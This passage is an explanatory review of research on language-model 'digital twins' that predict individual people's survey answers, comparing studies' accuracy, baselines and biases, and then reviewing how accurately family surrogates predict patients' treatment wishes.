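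Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first round, 1,052 finished the second, and the analysis covers only those who finished both.

For each of these people, Park and colleagues made five copies by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five different personas:

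- the person's age, gender, race, party and political ideology;
- a short paragraph in which the person described themselves as they might to a stranger;
- the person's answers to the personality questionnaire and to the rest of the General Social Survey;
- the interview transcript;
- the transcript and the survey answers together.

Each prompt contained up to four questions. The researchers deleted the person's answers to those questions from the persona but kept the answers to related questions. For example, when a copy predicted someone's opinion of sex before marriage, its persona could include that person's opinion of sex between people aged 14 to 16.

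Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey items that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother worked while they were growing up. A language model flagged 24 of them, and human checks found the other three. That left 150 scored items. With the 27 included, the interview copies would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table gives the share of answers each predictor got exactly right. It also gives each score as a percentage of retest agreement (normalised accuracy) and as a percentage of the distance from the most common answer's score to retest agreement (the rescaled score).

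| Predictor | Accuracy | Percentage of retest agreement | Percentage of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
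| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Copies given the combined persona match people's answers 92% as often as people match their own answers on a retest. Always guessing the most common answer reaches 75%, so these copies close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and 100%. Copies given only an interview or only a set of survey answers close half of the gap, and copies given only demographics or only self-descriptions close almost none of it.

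A predictor can also score higher than participants' retest agreement. On the 52 items with two options, participants repeated 88.4% of their answers and the combined copies scored 83.8%. At that level of retest agreement, the best possible predictor would score between 88.4% and 93.8%, so the copies fall short by about 5 to 10 points. Variation between runs lowers their score only slightly, because the copies repeated 95% of their answers when Park and colleagues ran them twice for 200 participants.

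Some of the copies' accuracy also depends on when people gave their answers. The personas and the scored answers both come from the first round, so Park and colleagues also scored the same copies against the answers people gave two weeks later. The combined copies fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, the survey copies from 69.3% to 67.7% and the interview copies from 69.4% to 68.5%. The demographic copies, whose personas contain little that changes in two weeks, lost only 0.1 points. The later answers are the better test of whether the copies reproduce lasting values. If the most common answer scores about the same in both rounds, the combined copies cover only a little over half of the distance on that test.

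### What an interview adds

To estimate how often the interviews revealed participants' survey answers, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and mark whether each person had stated the answer to each item, implied it or done neither. Participants had stated 10.5% of their answers and implied roughly another 31%.

Most of the stated answers were facts about people's lives. Participants stated the answer to 32% of the items on facts and behaviour, but 2% of those on political attitudes and 1% of those on social and moral attitudes. Looking up answers therefore adds very little accuracy on the items closest to a person's values. Even where a participant had neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview copies were 5 points more accurate than the demographic copies.

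Some of the implied answers are close to certain, but others are much less so. One participant described themselves as very liberal on almost everything, and the model treated this as grounds for inferring their view of the death penalty. That inference relies on what liberals usually think, so it will be wrong for a liberal who supports the death penalty. A copy given a long, personal interview can still use it mainly to infer which group the person belongs to.

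When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the accuracy of their simulated participants fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the participants' own phrasing seems to matter less than the information they gave. Interviews were more useful than survey answers for predicting people's background, work, religion and well-being, but less useful for predicting their attitudes.

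### The 85% figure

An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, is widely quoted for a figure of 85%. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, explain that the copies matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers two weeks later. The figure is not the share of answers that the copies got right.

Those copies used GPT-4o and the interviews. In the 2026 version, GPT-4o with interviews gets 65.6% of the 150 items right, for a normalised accuracy of 0.83. The drop from 0.85 probably comes mainly from removing the 27 overlapping items, which had made the interviews look more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 0.88 with the same interviews and 0.92 with survey answers added. (Park and colleagues average each person's own ratio, so their figures can differ slightly from those in the table.)

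The rise from 0.83 to 0.92 is much larger when measured from the baseline of always giving the most common answer. GPT-4o with interviews covered 31% of the distance between that baseline and retest agreement, while the best Opus copies covered 67%. Given only demographics, GPT-4o scored 56.2%, below the baseline.

### Personality, and choices with money at stake

The personality questionnaire measures five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The copies predicted answers about each trait without access to the person's other answers about it. The combined copies' trait scores correlated at 0.86 with the participants' own scores, compared with 0.73 for the demographic copies and 0.95 when the participants retook the questionnaire.

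These correlations are less impressive than they look because Park and colleagues computed them within each person, comparing the pattern of the person's five scores with the copy's. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a copy can do well by giving everyone that typical pattern. The demographic copies reached 0.73 even though their average error, 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average for everyone. The combined copies had an error of 0.47 and the retest an error of 0.30, so the copies closed about half of the gap between the sample average's error and the retest's. A stricter test is whether the copies' scores show which people score higher on a given trait. The interview copies' correlation on that test was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

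In the games, richer personas did not help. Participants divided $5 with a stranger who had no say in the split. They decided how much of $3 to send to a partner, knowing that the researchers would triple the amount sent and that the partner could keep all of it. They also played the partner's role. They chose how much of $4 to put into a shared pot, and whether to cooperate with another player or exploit them. The researchers told participants that one of the games, picked at random, would determine their bonus.

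On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics or a self-description, 0.28 with an interview, and 0.29 with survey answers or with both an interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample average gave an error of 0.28, and people's own retest gave 0.21. The copies given both were slightly better than the demographic copies at predicting who would be more generous or cooperative than others in the same game, but their correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the demographic copies and 0.44 for the retest.

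Noise cannot explain a correlation that low, because with a retest correlation of 0.44, a perfect copy could reach about 0.66, the square root of 0.44. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. This would fit the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people kept money that others had said they would give up to spare a stranger pain.

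The copies may have failed simply because nobody asked the participants about anything much like the games. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues propose adding hypothetical questions about dividing money between oneself and others. If copies with those answers still failed, we would have better evidence of a gap between the values people state and the choices they make with real money. This result shows only that a general interview and survey do not predict how someone will divide a few dollars.

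Fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. When it was fine-tuned on demographics alone, the model gave everyone the same answer in each game, and its error was still only 0.25. Predicting a single answer for everyone can produce a smaller error than predicting the sample average, because the median minimizes absolute error.

### Twin-2K-500

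Outside researchers cannot download the interviews that Park and colleagues collected. Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500 as a public alternative. In early 2025 they surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The personality questions include scales for empathy, environmental values and individualism.

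The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions on biases and prices. Toubia and colleagues held these out and put the rest of each person's answers into a persona. Their main copies, built with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2% and the participants' retest scored 81.7%. The researchers also varied the model, the format of the persona and the prompt, but every version scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* showed that, on this dataset, predicting the average human answer for everyone can beat copies of this kind.

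Some errors came from knowledge that the copies should not have used. For example, 98.8% of the copies correctly stated how many African countries belong to the United Nations, compared with about 10% of participants. Other errors concerned attitudes. About 45% of participants, but only 4% of the copies, said they would refuse a vaccine that could kill them but prevented a more dangerous flu. About 45% of participants supported increased deportations of people in the country illegally, compared with 26% of their copies.

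These held-out items are a limited test of values, because most of them concern shopping or come from well-known experiments on errors of reasoning.

### The Megastudy

Peng and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind Twin-2K-500, tested copies on unfamiliar material. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same panel to 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misleading news, views on redistribution and interest in luxury goods. Each copy used GPT-4.1 and the person's full Twin-2K-500 record.

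The copies' average accuracy was 0.748, barely above that of the empty persona. Copies given only the 14 demographic answers scored 0.746, and their difference from the full copies could be due to chance. The hundreds of answers about personality, abilities and preferences apparently added almost nothing to accuracy.

Peng and colleagues also checked, for each outcome, whether people who scored higher than others had copies that scored higher too. Here the extra information did help. The correlation between people's scores and their copies' scores averaged 0.197 with full personas, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with an empty persona. The last figure is above zero because people in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question. The correlation with full personas was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but an average of 0.197 is still weak.

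An example from the paper shows how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic copies answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Fuller copies answer 3 and 5. Each is still wrong by one point, but they put the two people in the right order. Copies like these could help a researcher find out who feels less in control, but they would give the wrong answer for either person.

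Peng and colleagues also tried other models, all from before 2026. These were GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour in experiments. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the copies misrepresented people.

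*Insufficient individuation* means that the copies were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' answers differed on average by 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those the model gave with an empty persona.

The copies also relied on *stereotyping*. They were even closer, at 0.132, to copies given only the person's demographics. A news release on the study, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the example of a copy answering as an average woman instead of as an individual woman.

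*Representation bias* means that accuracy differed between groups. Copies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Part of this difference may arise because some people answer less consistently than others. Park and colleagues found that their copies were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and people in the poorest households, and these two groups also changed their own answers most over two weeks.

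The copies had ideological biases too. They were more likely than the people they represented to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. This may be the most worrying distortion for someone who wants to copy a person's values, because it replaces some of the person's opinions with the model's usual ones.

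Finally, the copies showed *hyper-rationality*. They gave correct answers that people did not know, and they avoided some common biases. In one study, people were more likely to choose a green energy plan if they were already enrolled in it, but their copies were not. However, the copies did show famous biases. In a classic scenario about organ donation, they strongly favoured the default option even though the people did not. The copies' answers seem to reflect the published literature rather than the people they were supposed to represent.

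### Why the two sets of results differ

One explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's group reported correlations across questions within each person, which tend to be higher than correlations across people on a single question. The 2026 paper gives both, and the combined copies' correlation across people is 0.64 on survey items with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no items. These figures estimate the correlation between the attitudes underlying people's answers, and such estimates are usually higher than ordinary correlations, but this method could hardly account for the whole difference from 0.197.

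GPT-4o, the older model, was less accurate overall, but replacing a demographic persona with an interview raised its accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 9.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. A better model therefore does not explain the difference either.

A difference in subject matter between the persona and the test questions is a more promising explanation. The American Voices Project interview covers politics, religion, family and work, and so does the General Social Survey. The survey personas even contain answers from the same survey. Peng and colleagues instead used personality scales and reasoning tests to predict reactions to news stories, luxury goods and job advertisements. The same problem appears in the games in Park's study, where the interview contained almost nothing relevant and the correlation across people fell to 0.11. This matters for anyone who wants a copy to make decisions for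 them, because many of those decisions will concern things they never discussed.

Some of the new outcomes seem to have been hard to predict even with conventional statistical models. Peng and colleagues trained such a model on people's full records and their answers to the outcome it had to predict, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with data from 650 people. The copies, which had no examples of anyone's answers to the new questions, did as well as this model did after training on about 180 people. In a similar comparison by Park and colleagues, the interview copies were about as accurate as a conventional model trained on 200 people's answers to each item, and the combined copies matched one trained on about 840. On this evidence, the language models in both projects made reasonable use of the information they had. The comparison is less favorable when Peng and colleagues use accuracy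 instead of correlation, since a conventional model then needs only about 75 people to match the copies.

Park's copies may also have done well because the questions were familiar. Social scientists have used the General Social Survey for decades, and a language model may have learned from published work which of its answers tend to go together. That would make it easier to guess one answer from the others. Familiarity could explain why Park's copies did well on political attitudes, while Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations for political outcomes than for other outcomes, even though their personas included party and ideology. One of Peng's new political studies was about an unusual group, people who donate to both parties.

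Park and two others in his group have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth member holds equity in it. The group designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but revised the paper afterwards. Peng and colleagues declare no competing interests and have published their data, so others can try to build better copies of the same people.

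The two projects differ in their participants, personas and questions, so neither can settle the disagreement alone. Researchers could interview the Twin-2K-500 panel with the American Voices Project script, then test copies built from those interviews on both the General Social Survey and the 19 new studies. If the copies did well on both, the interviews would explain their accuracy. If they did well only on the General Social Survey, high scores on that survey would be weak evidence of how a copy would answer an unfamiliar question.

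## How much of the agreement concerns the individual

A copy can match a person's answers by predicting what most people say or by predicting how that person differs from most people. Accuracy counts both equally. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee separate the two. They apply their method to the copies from Twin-2K-500 and the Megastudy and to two other sets of predictions, and find that the copies mostly reproduce the average person. Park's group ran different tests on its own copies and got much better results for predicting the individual.

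### Taking an answer apart

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate three policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and an AI copy of each person predicts that person's ratings. The *item mean*, a policy's average rating across the three people, is 8 for free school meals, 5 for assisted dying and 2 for a ban on private cars.

Anna rates assisted dying at 8, a *deviation* of +3 from the item mean. Her deviations on the other two policies are both 0, so her average deviation is +1. This is her *general tendency* to give higher ratings than other people. The remaining +2 is *specific* to Anna and assisted dying.

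| Person and policy | Answer | Item mean | General tendency | Specific part | Copy's prediction | Prediction minus item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, school meals | 8 | 8 | +1 | −1 | 9 | +1 |
| Anna, assisted dying | 8 | 5 | +1 | +2 | 5 | 0 |
| Anna, car ban | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben, school meals | 9 | 8 | 0 | +1 | 9 | +1 |
| Ben, assisted dying | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
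| Ben, car ban | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Carla, school meals | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Carla, assisted dying | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Carla, car ban | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The copies' errors add up to 10 points over nine ratings, an average of 1.1 on a ten-point scale, so they score 89% with partial credit for near misses. But predicting the item mean for everybody also produces 10 points of error, and therefore the same score. The copies missed the biggest disagreement in the table, between Anna and Ben over assisted dying.

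To measure only what a copy gets right about differences between people, Ahn, Mao and Lee subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions. They then correlate what is left and square the result:

$$\text{de-meaned } R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)^2.$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to item $i$, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ is the copy's prediction and $\bar{z}_i$ is the item mean. Both sets of deviations in the table average zero, so $R^2$ can be calculated directly from their products and squares. Multiplying each person's deviation by the copy's and adding the nine products gives 2. The squared deviations add up to 18 for the people and 4 for the copies. De-meaned $R^2$ is therefore $2^2/(18 \times 4) = 0.056$, so the predictions explain 5.6% of the variance in deviations. When the item means are left in, the same predictions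 correlate with the answers at 0.88 and appear to explain 78% of the variance.

The same gap appears in real data, in the Megastudy's question about lack of control. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reports that full personas raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

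One round of answers can't show how much of Anna's +2 is stable. If she rates assisted dying again a month later, only part of her deviation may recur. That part is stable signal, and the rest is noise. In a large sample, the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions estimates the stable share of the variance.

The specific part includes views a person shares with a group as well as views peculiar to her. For example, a conservative may rate one policy well above the item mean and another well below it. These deviations cancel out in her average, so her conservatism hardly shows up as a general tendency and appears in the specific part instead.

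### What the copies recover

Two datasets are new here. One comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and the other from SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science studies. GPT-3 made the predictions for the voters. For SocSci210, Ahn, Mao and Lee used Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the studies, and scored it on the remaining 40.

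| Dataset and model | Copies' accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Copies' de-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline beat the copies in all four datasets, by 1 to 3 points. However, it needs human answers to the question it predicts. Someone who uses copies to avoid running a survey has no such answers, so the baseline helps interpret the copies' accuracy but is not a practical replacement for them.

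Low values of de-meaned $R^2$ could also result from noise in people's answers. We can check this with Twin-2K-500, because its participants answered 49 suitable items twice, typically about four weeks apart. Stable differences accounted for 61.2% of the variance in their deviations, and the rest was noise. A perfect copy could therefore have explained 61.2% of the variance, but the actual copies explained 5.3%.

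The stable 61.2% consists of 6.4 points for people's general tendencies and 54.8 points for the specific part. The small share for general tendencies is not surprising, because the 49 items include reasoning problems, opinions on policies and guesses about public opinion, and a person's average deviation over such a mixture doesn't mean very much. On the ten items about people's own views on policies, general tendencies accounted for 18.9% of the variance and the specific part for 55.7%.

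Ahn, Mao and Lee then estimated how much of the variance in each part the copies' predictions could explain. The predictions explained 32% of the variance in the general tendencies and 10% in the stable specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same item explained 88% and 58%, respectively. These figures are below 100% because the earlier answer is itself noisy.

The earlier answer isn't a fair comparison, because the personas contained no answers to these 49 items. Its 58% shows that people have lasting, specific opinions that a copy could reproduce, but it may not have been possible to infer those opinions from the personas.

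### Is the individual signal real, and could a copy find more?

An $R^2$ of 4 or 5% is small, but the copies clearly contain some information about the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee tested this by shuffling the Megastudy predictions, so that each person's answers were compared with predictions made for someone else in the same study. If the predictions had contained no individual information, shuffling would have made no difference. De-meaned $R^2$ was 4.44% with the correct pairing, but across 10,000 shuffles it averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%.

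More detailed personas helped a little. In the Megastudy, de-meaned $R^2$ was 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics, 2.5% with a summary of the person's survey answers and 4.4% with the full record.

Ridge regression, a conventional statistical method, predicted the deviations better than the language models did from the same records. It predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the person's other answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. In Ahn, Mao and Lee's tests, it explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language models, and 9.0% in the Megastudy, about twice as much.

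The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the item it was predicting. The language model had to infer without those answers how, say, a high empathy score bears on a vaccination dilemma. The result suggests that the copies failed to use some of the information in the personas. The personas also seem to leave out a lot, or at least express it in ways that a weighted sum can't use, since even the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500.

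Fine-tuning a model on human answers to teach it these connections made the copies differ more from one another, but mostly in ways that did not match the differences between people. In the Megastudy, the spread of the copies' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of people's answers. But the specific signal they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations, and the average error in their item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, the spread rose from 58% to 72%, and the copies lost nearly all the specific signal they had recovered before.

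Fine-tuning can disappoint because its gains may not carry over to new studies, as SocSci210 shows. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the studies in its training data but only 0.7% on the held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.5% and 1.8% respectively. This fits with the success of the fine-tuned Qwen model in Park's project, because that model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Like the regression, it could learn what each part of a persona implies for each question, but that doesn't help with questions nobody has answered yet.

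Few published studies have tested predictions for individuals this closely. Ahn, Mao and Lee searched for papers since January 2023 that use language models in place of human respondents, and found 52 that reported data and favoured the practice. They classified each paper by the strongest test it reported. Only 6 scored predictions for each person over several answers, and none of these reported the score from giving everyone the average or majority answer. Another 11 compared the distributions of people's and models' answers. The other 35 met neither definition, although some evaluated predictions for individuals in other ways. The count is only a rough guide to the field because it uses a strict definition of individual testing and includes some papers added by hand. One of the 6 is the 2024 version of Park's paper, but the 2026 version does report the score of the most common answer.

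### Copies compared with less personal copies

The opposing evidence is worth taking seriously, partly because of that baseline. On the General Social Survey, the copies built from interviews and surveys beat the most common answer by more than 13 points, whereas the copies in *Item-Mean Surrogates* did worse than the average. Park and colleagues also tested whether each copy resembled its own person more than it resembled a less personal copy.

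In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the survey with an empty persona 200 times, once for each of 200 participants, and gave nearly the same answers every time. The combined copies agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with this generic simulation 64% of the time. Copies built from demographics agreed more often with the generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%).

The 73% and the 64% overlap, because people often give the generic answer themselves. By a rough count from other figures in the paper, a combined copy gives the generic answer to about 64 of 100 questions and is right on about 49 of them. It gives a different answer to the other 36 or so and is right on about 24, whereas the generic answer would have been right on at most 9. Information about the person therefore changes about a third of the copy's answers, for a net gain of about 15 correct answers in 100.

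A copy might agree with a person only because it reflects the person's demographic group. Park's group tested this by comparing each copy with a stereotype, a second copy given only the person's age, gender, race, party and ideology. Copies built from both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the stereotype (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1). Copies built from only one of these sources agreed slightly more often with the stereotype, but slightly more often with the person when Park's group counted only answers that the person repeated two weeks later. When the combined copies and the stereotype gave different answers, the combined copies matched the person 64% of the time and the stereotype about a quarter of the time. The 3.6-point lead is narrow, but the stereotype is often correct, and the cases where the answers differed show that the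 combined copies contain information about the person beyond demographics.

The paper's nearest equivalent to de-meaned $R^2$ is a *Brier skill score*. For the same 200 people, the model stated how probable each answer option was. The Brier score is based on the squared gaps between these probabilities and the person's actual answer, and the skill score compares the result with a forecaster who knows only how the whole sample answered:

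$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{copy's Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of the sample's answer shares}}.$$

A copy built only from how opinion divides on each question, with no information about the person, scores 0. Demographic copies scored 0.03, interview copies 0.21 and combined copies 0.28.

This score and de-meaned $R^2$ are not interchangeable, but both measure what a copy adds to knowledge of the item. Copies given only demographics did about equally badly in the two projects, at 3% in Park's and 2% in the Megastudy. Richer personas raised the figure to 28% in Park's but only 4% in the Megastudy. The projects probably conflict because of what the extra information contributed.

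### Why the two projects disagree

Measured agreement depends partly on the choice of statistic. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* scored copies of the Twin-2K-500 participants in two ways. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions within one person were medium to large.

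But Park's copies also did much better across people. For combined copies on survey items with ordered answers, the correlation was 0.64, or 0.74 after correction for noise. The square of the uncorrected figure is 41%, about nine times the figure for the Megastudy. The 0.64 is an estimate for underlying attitudes, so it is probably a little high. But the interview copies' ordinary correlation of 0.56 on personality scores still gives 31% when squared, so the choice of statistic can't explain most of the difference between the studies.

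The choice of model doesn't seem to make much difference either. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well on the General Social Survey after correction for noise on both sides. On the Twin-2K-500 items, eight combinations of model and prompt explained between 3.9% and 6.2% of the variance in deviations. None of the eight used a model as recent as Opus 5.5, so a newer model might do better there.

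Subject matter looks more promising. Ahn, Mao and Lee divided the 49 Twin-2K-500 items into three sets. Ten items asked whether participants supported various policies, ten asked what share of the public supported the same policies, and the remaining 29 formed the third set. Each figure is in percentage points of the variance in deviations within its set.

| Set of items | Stable specific part | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the copies |
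|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Other 29 items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The copies succeeded almost entirely on items about people's own policy views, where they recovered 13.4 points, about a quarter of the stable signal specific to each person. On the other 29 items they recovered almost none, although people's answers contained nearly as much of this signal. The policy result might encourage someone who wants to copy political attitudes.

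But "politics" is too broad an explanation. The second set concerned the same ten policies, and the copies recovered only 1.5 points there, although the response scales also differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Peng's group found that copies did worse on political outcomes than on others. In the election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism, which is surely a political attitude too.

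A better explanation is how relevant the persona is to the question. A person's party and ideology, which the Twin-2K-500 personas include, predict her support for a policy much better than her estimate of its popularity. The results from Park's project, which compared survey and interview personas using the same people and model, follow the same pattern. Survey personas contain the person's other attitudes, and copies based on them had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 on political attitudes, compared with 0.28 for copies based on interviews. On facts about people's lives, which interviews cover well, agreement was 0.33 with surveys and 0.46 with interviews.

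*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* more directly varied the information each copy was given about a person. On a personality questionnaire, copies given only the most relevant information did nearly as well as those given all of it, while copies given only demographics did much worse. The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount.

If this is right, both projects' results can be correct. Copies can recover much of what is individual about a person's answers when the persona includes her views on related questions, but very little when it doesn't.

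### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could start without collecting new data. The participants in Park's study answered the General Social Survey twice, so researchers can split their deviations into stable signal and noise, as in Twin-2K-500. Park and colleagues make the de-identified survey answers and the copies' answers available to academic researchers. Calculating de-meaned $R^2$ and the recovery of the specific part from these answers would make the two projects' results comparable. Running Opus 5.5 on the public Twin-2K-500 personas would show whether a newer model gets different results on that dataset.

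The decisive test would vary only how closely the information in each persona relates to the question. Researchers could keep the people, model and questions from Park's study, delete the answer to the target question from each persona, and then delete the most closely related answers and interview passages a few at a time. For a question about abortion, they might first remove the person's other answers about abortion, then those about sex and religion, and finally her party and ideology.

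If the copies recovered a tenth or less of the specific part after the close neighbours were deleted, closeness would explain the conflict, and the low Twin-2K-500 scores would better indicate how a copy handles unfamiliar questions. If recovery stayed high, either the interviews must contain something about the person that hundreds of questionnaire answers don't, or the model must be unusually good at predicting answers to this particular survey. Repeating the deletions with newly written questions on the same subjects would distinguish between these explanations.

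## Comparison with people who know the person

Another way to judge a copy is to compare how well it predicts the target's answers with how well someone who has known the target for years, such as a husband or daughter, predicts them. If both are tested on the same questions, the target's own inconsistency lowers both scores, so it is less likely to distort the comparison.

Medicine has a lot of data on how well people can judge what someone close to them would want, because relatives often have to do this for patients. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when key choices come up. Many have left no *advance directive*, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept. Doctors then usually turn to a relative or partner, called the family surrogate.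 Under a standard called *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else for the patient.

### How often relatives are right

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether his wife has correctly guessed what treatment he would want, so researchers study patients who can still decide for themselves. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe 16 such studies, which they had analysed in a systematic review the year before. Each study gave patients hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months he is unlikely to wake up. The patient said whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped, and his surrogate,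 the person who would decide for him, separately predicted his answer.

Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were correct in about 68% of cases. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a similar median agreement of 71% across studies.

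It is less clear whether talking with the patient helps. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values.

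These percentages, like a copy's score, need a baseline. Shalowitz and colleagues built one from opinion polls, using no information about individual patients. Their rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. If a scenario gave no figures, the rule predicted acceptance when the description was hopeful and refusal when it was gloomy. On the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

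In some studies, relatives predict a person's answers less accurately than a baseline does. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment after a stroke. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall, but its table shows that they would have done better in three of the four scenarios by always giving the patients' most common answer.

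| Choice put to the patient | Surrogates' agreement | Agreement from always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Only five of the 200 patients would have chosen no treatment over the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.18 for that choice and −0.02 for the remaining scenario, which offered a more complicated trial. The surrogates evidently knew what people generally want after a stroke, but their answers contained hardly any information about what their own relative would want.

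Swiss partners' predictions show the same weakness. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over from a survey in 2019 and 2020. If they were incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment. Partners predicted the respondents' answers correctly 81.3% of the time. About a tenth of partners said they had no idea. Those who gave an answer were right about 91% of the time, less often than if they had all said "forgo".

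More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Those who said they knew them very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they knew them poorly. Some of that difference may reflect willingness to guess, because "no idea" never counted as correct.

Meier and colleagues cite earlier evidence that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. A wife who does this will usually be right when her husband wants what most people want and wrong when his preferences are unusual, which is when her knowledge of him should be most valuable.

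### Machines on the same task

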